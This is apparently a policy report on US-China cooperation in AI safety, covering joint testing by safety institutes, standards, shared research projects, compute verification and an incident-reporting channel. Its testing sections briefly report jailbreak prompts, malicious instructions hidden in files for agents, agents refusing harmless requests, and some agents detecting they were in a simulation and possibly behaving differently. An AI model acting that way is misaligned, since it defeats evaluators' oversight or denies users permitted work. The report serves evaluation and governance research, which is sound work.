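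Inspect, a program from the British institute, gives a model tasks and tools, scores the results and keeps a log that investigators can read step by step. Moonshot, a Singaporean program unrelated to the Chinese developer of the same name, runs large sets of questions through a model and collects the answers for scoring. Both are open-source, so a Chinese institute could use them immediately without joining any group or agreement.

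The pilot tested a publicly downloadable model on public questions that most good models already answered correctly. The institutes chose easy material because they wanted to find out whether they would get the same score. Their scores on school mathematics differed. Singapore's first result was 89.9%, while the American institute got 96.4% and the British one 94.8%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three had asked the model to reason step by step and shown it eight worked examples. When they compared their programs and logs, they found differences in how long the model could write and in how the software picked the final answer out of its text. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

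The gap was larger on the reading test, this time because the teams deliberately used different instructions. The American team spent time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others gave basic instructions. The model scored 82.7% in the United States, 77.5% in Singapore and 73.3% in Britain. If a standard had set a threshold of 80%, the same model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the other two. Governments that want to know the worst a model can do should follow the American approach, since a criminal would also spend time on the instructions. They would also need to agree on how much time to spend, because a government that wanted to keep its own company's model below the threshold could make less effort.

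For the second exercise, the institutes gave each model about 700 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, copyright, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Some languages were tested with only part of the set. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The share of acceptable answers was usually slightly lower in other languages than in English. The weakest results were for jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

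Another AI model also graded the answers, and its grades differed from human graders' in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Two countries that relied on automatic grading could therefore report different levels of safety for the same model just because they used different graders.

The hacking part of this exercise shows how a common tool can save work. The members agreed on the settings beforehand, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 100 messages, and Britain ran everything in Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made review faster than in the pilot, when the institutes had to look for differences afterwards. The French benchmark alone took 130,000 runs.

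Agents did much worse than chatbots. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. Some were requests to commit fraud, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using its tools incorrectly. About 30% of the harmless English tasks had execution errors, so a standard would have to count these separately from harmful actions.

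South Korea repeated some of these tests at 11 settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant difference. So a standard doesn't have to fix every setting, and only experiments can establish which ones it must. The choice of grader mattered more. One AI grader disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. They were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, which may have changed their behaviour. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the separate hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

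Members did not have equal influence. In the language exercise, Singapore built the tools and led the analysis, while Kenya assessed the Swahili answers and wrote them up. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls this "extractive collaboration", because Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. The label is a little harsh, since Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks of its own for the next exercise. But neither China nor the United States would accept a role like Kenya's, so a joint exercise between them would need two teams that each ran the whole test.

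China's absence also affected the testing. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, while a team in Guangzhou would have applied different laws. Some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer made sense in the Canadian setting.

### Standards as a commercial weapon

Critics argue that states use common standards to help their own companies, and actions by both rivals support that argument. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to get the encryption technology through a small group of Chinese companies. The United States protested, China suspended the requirement in 2004, and ISO's members rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006.

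The American safety institute, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It found them less capable than American models and far easier to turn against their users. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who oversaw the institute, presented the report as proof that American AI dominates. The findings may well be right, but a Chinese official has little reason to accept the institute's safety tests when the person overseeing it uses the results to promote American AI.

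The best protection against standards that favor particular companies is to write them around results. The draft cyber standard tests whether a model can break into a network, which a developer can show using either Nvidia or Huawei chips. If it required attestation by a particular American chip, it would help that chip's maker win sales. Companies also have less to gain from a test method than from a wireless standard such as WAPI, since nobody has to pay a royalty each time a model is tested. The greater commercial danger is in the cloud companies' listing conditions, because a dominant provider can change them by itself, whereas WAPI needed the approval of ISO's members.

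### Same words, different practice

Rivals can agree on a text more easily than they can carry it out in the same way. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a promise of "AI safety" can cover runaway systems, hacking and political stability in Chinese but only some of these in English. China could truthfully report that a chatbot had passed a strict safety test when most of the questions concerned forbidden content, and the United States could announce that a model met its cyber standard after testers had made only a half-hearted attempt to get it to hack.

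Governments sometimes have to accept vague wording to reach any agreement, and a vague text can lead to a better one. But the pilot exercise suggests an easier remedy, which is to test the same public model and compare the scores. Three friendly institutes thought they were using the same methods, found within weeks that they weren't, and corrected the differences. Rivals could find differences in the same way without exposing a secret model. To learn whether the other government acted when a model failed, they would still need inspections, or at least a way to see whether a company had delayed or restricted a release.

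### The plan to exchange testing methods

On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would be part of a new dialogue on "superintelligence", or AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent did not specify which tests the governments would discuss or which institutions would take part.

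Nine days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He added that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. President Xi, who had asked in July for shared rules and technical standards, called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes. The exchange of testing methods was therefore still a plan after the summit.

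Trump's position rules out a treaty that sets a binding threshold, and probably any international body that could delay an American release. A binding threshold would also be premature while testers can't reliably get the same score for the same model. His position still allows an exchange of testing methods, which obliges nobody to act.

The most useful first step would be to repeat the 2024 pilot with China included. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each test one American and one Chinese open-weight model on public questions, then exchange settings, programs and logs. The original pilot took about two months of weekly meetings and involved no secret models or questions. The two institutes could then try a few retired hacking exercises, and move on to secret exercises only after they could explain why their scores differed.

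## Choosing and running joint safety research

Repeating a test on a public model, as the safety institutes did in their 2024 pilot, reveals very little sensitive information, but other safety research reveals more. A better way to control AI agents might also make them more useful to an army, and a study of biological weapons needs experts whose knowledge governments keep secret. The United States and China would therefore need a way to choose between projects before starting any.

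### Four risks

Bucknall and colleagues propose checking each project for four risks.

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable everywhere. In one widely used method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people rated highly. This made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers, but also much better at following instructions.

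A joint project can also help a country's rival more than the country itself. Testers look for instructions that bring out a model's best performance, as the American team did in the 2024 pilot. One such instruction, to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some products. In a joint project, a country with better techniques of this kind would be giving them to its rival.

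Some projects expose secrets that have little to do with AI. Researchers can't estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's power grid without learning where the grid is weak.

A hostile partner could exploit joint work, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software or using shared chips for its own purposes.

Bucknall and colleagues applied the four risks to four areas of research:

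| Area | Advances dangerous capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and good practice) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared chips and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
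| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Joint work on protocols carries the least risk because it mostly involves organizing existing knowledge. Verification research aims to confirm claims about a model, which seldom improves the model, and the parties can limit it to facts they have already agreed to disclose. Infrastructure is riskier because people can use chips and software for almost anything. Evaluating models for hacking ability or weapons knowledge requires specialists, who may reveal more than they intend.

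### Are the first two really easier?

These ratings are preliminary judgements and leave out benefits, so a project that achieved nothing would get a perfect score. Protocols score well partly because they add little to what researchers know. They are also riskier than the table suggests, because governments have used technical standards to favour their own companies, as China tried to do with WAPI.

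The rating for verification is too generous for some of the research it covers. Methods that work outside the chip, such as power meters and arithmetic based on bills, deserve the rating. But engineers who want to build a verification feature into a chip need unpublished details of its design, and those details could also help someone attack it, so that kind of research should be grouped with infrastructure.

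Hidden flaws are also more serious in verification than in the other areas, because a flawed verification tool could let one government break an agreement undetected for years, while a flaw in a shared testing program would spoil some scores. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying large rewards to outsiders who find faults. This should work fairly well for software, although an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may keep it secret for later use. It would not help much with chips, which outsiders can't inspect as easily as published code.

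### Measuring training compute together

A joint method for counting the operations in a training run is one of the safer projects the two countries could choose. To test such a method, they would need a training run whose true size they already knew. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^22 operations. An American team could train it on Nvidia chips and a Chinese team on Huawei chips, each at home. Both teams would estimate the number of operations from bills, chip counters and power readings, then compare their estimates with the known answer. With 256 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, the training would take less than five days. The teams could then repeat the exercise while trying to hide extra work from each other.

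This project would hardly advance AI capabilities, because developers already have programs that show when chips are idle. Such a program could help a developer keep its chips busier, and raising their use from 40% to 44% of peak speed would yield a tenth more computation.

If the Chinese team learned how American companies run clusters of 100,000 chips, it would gain more than the American team, so the project should stay small. The US government would learn how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. The Chinese government may mind that more than the US government minds revealing anything on its side, but it could reveal less by using an older chip.

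The teams could protect chip designs by using only counters that the manufacturers have documented publicly.

The main danger is a hidden flaw in the program. If it missed a tenth of the operations in one number format, a developer who used that format could perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations while the program recorded fewer than 10^26. Each team should therefore write its own program from the same published description. The two programs would probably give different totals if one contained a flaw, and neither country would have to install the other's software in its data centers. With these precautions, the project meets all four criteria.

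### Testing for biological weapons knowledge together

The United States and China both have reason to want a joint test of whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests for help with such weapons less reliably than American models did. Experts from both countries have also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, which warns about this danger. The signatories include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosafety center.

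Writing the test together is a much worse idea than signing a statement. A good set of questions identifies the difficult steps in making a weapon, and the answer key explains how to get past them. Anyone who obtained both could study them or train a model on them. A developer who wanted a dangerous model could also use the scores to track its progress.

The best questions for testing whether a model can help build weapons might come from classified research, which neither government would show the other. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish their results, could unintentionally break security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. A partner who knew the questions could also train its own model to answer them wrongly and so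 appear harmless.

The two countries could still share the design of an experiment. In an uplift study, some volunteers attempt a task with an AI model, others attempt it with only the internet, and researchers compare the results. The task can be a harmless one that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Suppose each group has 100 novices, and 20% succeed with the model compared with 10% without it. The ten-point gap has a margin of error of almost ten points either way, so the model might have made almost no difference. If the other country repeated the study and got the same result, the combined margin would fall to about seven points, and the effect would be fairly clear.

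Each country would have to send the other only four numbers: the number of volunteers and the number of successes in each of the two groups. Neither would share its pathogens, secret questions or unreleased models.

Scientists from both countries made a similar recommendation in April 2026 at the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety in London. They urged each leading AI power to build its own capacity to test models for biological and hacking dangers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement.

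### From permission to closure

A project that passes the four-risk test still needs rules. The compute-measuring project is a convenient example.

American export rules mostly exempt published research, but they cover unpublished technical details of controlled products. Explaining such details to a Chinese colleague in a California office can count as an export to China. Researchers therefore have to check whether the Commerce Control List covers their subject and whether their partners are on the sanctions lists. Chinese researchers may need approval to send important data abroad, and China also restricts the export of some AI technology.

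Both governments should also approve the project in writing. Between 2018 and 2022, the United States ran a programme called the China Initiative, which investigated Chinese researchers working in the country (*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, 2026). Scientists will want proof that officials knew about their work and agreed to it.

Each team would give the other government its members' names, employers, sources of funding and any military links. Either government could reject a person without giving a reason. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the usual checks pay little attention to the particular technology, so officials should also ask what each person could learn from the project. A Huawei chip designer would be a reasonable choice for a project on test questions but not for one on Nvidia's counters.

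The teams should use open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, because both sides can download them anyway. Such models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists, companies and officials from 13 countries. Findings about them would therefore still be relevant to fairly recent systems.

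Each team would use its own data center, so neither could watch the other's training run. They could exchange hashes of their records every day, and each could then ask to see the other's records from a few randomly chosen hours.

The code and a description of the method would be public. Only agreed figures and the few hours of raw records chosen for checking would cross the border, and all other raw records would stay in the country that produced them. Each team would open the other's files on a computer disconnected from the rest of its network.

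The teams should agree on publication rules before they have any results. They could publish everything after a 30-day review in which either government could remove specific technical details but not suppress a conclusion. If a government could withhold results that embarrassed its companies, the published results would be misleading.

Either side should be able to end the project without accusing the other of anything. Work should pause automatically if there is a leak, a model's abilities jump unexpectedly, or a new law or blacklisting affects one of the institutions. Sanctions on Huawei disrupted the British inspections of its equipment, so the written permission should give the teams time, perhaps 60 days, to finish their measurements and return or delete unpublished material.

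### Publish, compare or share a cluster

| | Open publication | Parallel work with exchanged results | Jointly funded computing cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other side gets | Finished papers and code | Designs, settings and results | Computing time, and contact with people and systems |
| Main benefit | Anyone can check and use the work | Two independent answers to the same question | Both teams can observe the same experiment |
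| Main danger | Criminals can read it too | One team may falsify its results | Hidden flaws, spying and disputes over control |
| If relations collapse | The papers remain available | Each side keeps its own work | Somebody has to take over the machines |
| American and Chinese experience | Academics do it routinely | Their governments have only discussed exchanging test methods | None |

Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared research cluster because some safety experiments need more computing power than universities can afford. Its members could pool their money, as countries do for the particle physics laboratory CERN, and use the cluster to test verification methods. They might also notice if a member used it to build something dangerous.

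A cluster of 700 H100s in a third country would score 11.1 million units of processing performance, just under the 12 million at which the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for service to Chinese companies. If the host were Singapore, the chips would need a licence to enter the country anyway. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $12 million a year. In a year, at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 9 × 10^24 operations, less than the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk.

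Chinese companies own more than a thousand times as much computing power as such a cluster would provide, so China would gain very little by misusing it. Close contact with the other side's engineers and software would be more valuable to a spy. A cluster this size would finish the compute-measuring experiment in less than two days, and the two countries don't have enough other joint projects to justify it.

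Parallel work suits rival powers better than research that requires access to each other's machines. Each team has to reproduce the other's result, which produces stronger evidence than publication alone. A team can still lie about what it found, but if the model is public, other laboratories can repeat the experiment and expose the lie.

### Existing ties and new limits

American and Chinese academics already work together more than relations between their governments might suggest. Stanford University's 2022 AI Index, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, found that the two countries produced more joint AI papers than any other pair. The number of these papers had grown fivefold since 2010 and was 2.7 times that of the next pair, Britain and China. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors and was still ahead in 2022, the last year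 with complete data. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

These figures predate several new restrictions. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, a year after the academy helped host an international meeting on AI safety. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, refused papers from some Chinese scholars and barred them from reviewing because of American sanctions, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. The China Association for Science and Technology and several other Chinese organisations then boycotted it. Sixteen Chinese scientific societies later set up their own initiative on AI governance.

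*Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States has also been falling for years. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told Chen that the two countries need clear boundaries between security and development. A few days later, China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reported a call for Washington to lift its restrictions on research cooperation altogether. The Fudan proposal is more realistic, because a list of permitted subjects would let scientists continue some work even if the restrictions stay.

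The two governments first signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979 and renewed it in December 2024 for five years, with new provisions on data and intellectual property. ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from a Chinese state news service, describes the agreement as narrower than before and mentions public health, environmental science and disaster prevention among its subjects. The US State Department said in 2024 that the agreement covered only basic research and would not help to develop critical and emerging technologies. It is therefore a poor basis for work on AI, but it shows that the two countries can renew a science agreement despite their rivalry by leaving out the most contentious subjects.

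*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* finds that Britain and Germany have integrated their AI research with America's but not with China's. China has fewer important partners, but its influence is growing. If the two research communities separate further, scientists in other countries may have to choose between them.

### Two lists of priorities

Scientists from the rival countries meet mainly to agree on what to study. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries in April 2025, and they produced the first Singapore Consensus. They grouped research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems in use. After a second meeting in May 2026, a new version added a fourth area, preparing society for attacks and failures that are not prevented.

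Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed to the 2026 version, as did employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Although Huawei is blacklisted, its experts can evidently still help write a public document. British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part, but the list of contributors includes no one from the American institute.

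The 2026 version claims that countries often lose little or no competitive advantage by sharing research priorities and results. This is true of the list of priorities itself, but less true of some items on it, such as methods for making AI agents reliable, which companies would like to sell.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and more political. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started them in October 2023. At the first meeting, in Oxford, participants recommended red lines that would require a developer to shut down an AI system and all its copies, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the specific red lines that participants proposed at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. In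 Venice that September, participants discussed how to enforce them and called for independent research into verification, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that participants at the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, asked for research into systems that are safe by design.

By the London meeting in 2026, the scientists were more worried about the near future. They predicted that within a year, people with few resources could carry out some kinds of cyberattack that only states could manage before. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model would be tested and its release delayed, and to make these levels legally binding.

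The London statement and the 2026 Singapore Consensus both recommend filtering dangerous biological material out of training data and having companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. American and Chinese teams could study filtering in parallel on open-weight models, as long as they shared their methods and results but not their lists of dangerous documents.

Neither series of meetings has carried out such an experiment. The participants speak only for themselves, and governments can ignore them. But unofficial talks sometimes lead to official ones. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander believe it helped prepare the way for the meeting between the US and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024.

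### Measuring each other's nuclear explosions

American and Soviet scientists went much further in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons of TNT. Fourteen years later they still had not ratified it, because they disagreed about how to check the size of a test.

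The Soviet Union favoured seismometers, which detect ground shaking from far away. The United States preferred CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses sent along the cable show how quickly it shortens, and so how fast the shock wave is moving. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, explains that a larger explosion produces a faster initial shock wave, so analysts can use the speed to calculate the explosion's size.

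In 1987 the American and Soviet governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. The specialists decided to test the verification methods on real nuclear explosions, one in each country, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The foreign ministers signed the agreement for the experiment in Moscow in May 1988.

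The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place at the Nevada Test Site on 17 August 1988, and a Soviet team measured it alongside the Americans. The second took place on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, where an American team had set up its equipment. President Reagan said in a statement that day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Lamb considers CORRTEX more intrusive than seismic monitoring. That is hard to dispute, because CORRTEX requires foreign technicians to work next to the bomb.

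Scientists elsewhere could use seismic records to check the size of the second explosion. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated it as 113 kilotons, well below the treaty's limit.

In 1990 the two countries agreed on verification rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December. The last Soviet nuclear test had taken place two months earlier, so the Americans never needed the new rules for a Soviet explosion. The personal contacts turned out to be more useful. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". After the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists from the same laboratories worked together to secure Russia's nuclear materials.

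The compute-measuring project would copy the best feature of this experiment, in which both sides measured the same kind of event and compared their answers. But most of the other conditions are missing for AI. The nuclear scientists were trying to make an existing treaty work, with a limit both governments had accepted, while the United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI training. A training run also produces no signal comparable to that of a nuclear explosion, which releases a definite amount of energy and shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away.

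The two governments owned the weapons laboratories and could order them to cooperate, whereas the most advanced AI belongs to companies that have to protect it from one another as well as from foreign states. The politics also differed, because relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and both leaders wanted an agreement. The experiment resolved a technical dispute that was holding up a treaty, but it probably would not have persuaded two governments that didn't want a treaty to seek one.

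### The case for refusing

President Trump argued against cooperation after his summit with President Xi in September 2026. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He estimated the American lead at a year or more.

There are good reasons to refuse joint research. Safety research often makes AI more reliable, which could lead China's military to use it more. Joint projects also bring engineers together, and rules can't fully stop them from sharing sensitive knowledge in conversation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that any cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

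Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which Bill Gates founded in 1998, gives some support to both sides of the argument. In 2015 its researchers invented deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models and benefited developers everywhere, including in the United States. But the laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that American joint ventures gave China's technology industry a considerable boost. An American could reasonably regret the laboratory only if they cared about staying ahead and not about progress in the field.

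According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that the United States also learns from talks on AI safety, gaining valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. This is a good argument to use in Washington, but it could hinder the talks, because Chinese officials can read it and decide to say less.

Refusing to cooperate doesn't protect Americans from unsafe Chinese models. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, including a terrorist in the United States. If a Chinese developer learned to remove knowledge of biological weapons from its next model, Americans would be safer, and the model would not be meaningfully more useful to China's army. For the same reason, Washington offered Moscow locks for its nuclear weapons.

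The critics are right about research that makes AI agents more obedient and reliable, which is also some of the most important safety research. The United States should not do this research with China while trying to stay ahead, although American scientists will probably publish much of it anyway. But China would not learn how to build a better model from a common method of counting operations or from four numbers in an uplift study.

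## Warning the other government of serious incidents

An incident channel is an agreed line for one government to warn another about a serious AI incident. A government whose networks are under attack by a runaway AI agent needs to know within hours where the agent came from. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel. By early December they had not publicly explained who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning.

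### From Woodside to Shenzhen

Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* dates the idea to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and their governments announced a channel for consulting each other about AI. Officials held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a technology.

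According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led China's delegation, with support from technical agencies, while the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. China seems to have treated the meeting as a way to steady the whole relationship, and the United States as a discussion of particular dangers. Both governments called the meeting constructive but issued no joint statement.

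In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The wording that Geopolitechs quotes covers only those decisions, so either military could still use AI to detect missiles or suggest targets. The Los Angeles Times describes the statement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails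 with a competitor. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that in early September the two sides were still planning their first meeting. Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks, and suggested that American and Chinese developers "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, was sounding out Chinese officials on the American proposals.

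The negotiators have also changed. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handle trade, now deal with AI too. Fudan University researchers see a practical reason for this, since the trade teams meet often and have a stable way of working. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the AI talks.

### One agreement in two versions

In Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passages each government published. The table adds what each side reported about the Shenzhen summit of 19 November.

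| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | Communication about "SI incidents" | Communication about "AI incidents" |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Humans always involved in military decisions; no autonomous "major military actions" | AI should remain under human control |

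The September texts are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text refers to AI throughout. The difference is mostly a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble if an official took "super intelligence" literally and decided that an accident with an ordinary model did not need reporting. A list of examples would prevent that, but neither text contains one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) immediately noted that nobody knew which incidents would count.

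The two accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then described the agreement as a ban on autonomous "major military actions", a weaker promise. A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first version but perhaps not the second. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. The account does not mention weapons.

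No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. This makes it weaker than the Lima agreement, which the White House at least published, although the military agreement covers far more weapons.

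### Has the dialogue met?

Officials have talked about AI. Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit, and at a meeting in New York, Bessent and He agreed in principle to coordinate. They were due to discuss the channel again in Shenzhen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Neither government appears to have confirmed that the Shenzhen session took place or described any result.

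Nobody has publicly taken charge of the channel. Shortly before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on the channel's staff, the threshold for an alert or what a government should do after receiving one. The summit did not settle these matters. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, a weaker commitment than the September promise to establish one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

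### What a working channel needs

A warning has to go from the developer to its own government, then to the other government, and then to whoever runs the affected computers. The first step is a duty on developers to report, because a government can't pass on what it doesn't know. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* lists some that already exist. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", such as theft of a model's parameters or loss of control. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report, and Chinese rules also require rapid reports. But the American rules are state laws, and New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. Federal officials running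 a channel to Beijing would need a rule requiring developers to report to them directly.

The two governments also have to define an incident. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose defining it as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude gradual problems, such as a model that slowly becomes less reliable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a similar threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo expects a lower threshold that would include an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country.

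Both governments need someone who can understand each alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has a single structure with both the ability to evaluate models and authority over national security. Elmgren and Koh suggest that each government pair two agencies. In Washington, the State Department would lead and the American AI safety institute would supply the engineers. The State Department already runs the American side of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, an office for exchanging notices about nuclear weapons. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator.

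Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily. They also hope the Cyberspace Administration could pass a message to engineers without first sending it up the political hierarchy. That seems optimistic, because the Administration is also a Communist Party body, and its officials might hesitate to reply to the US government without instructions.

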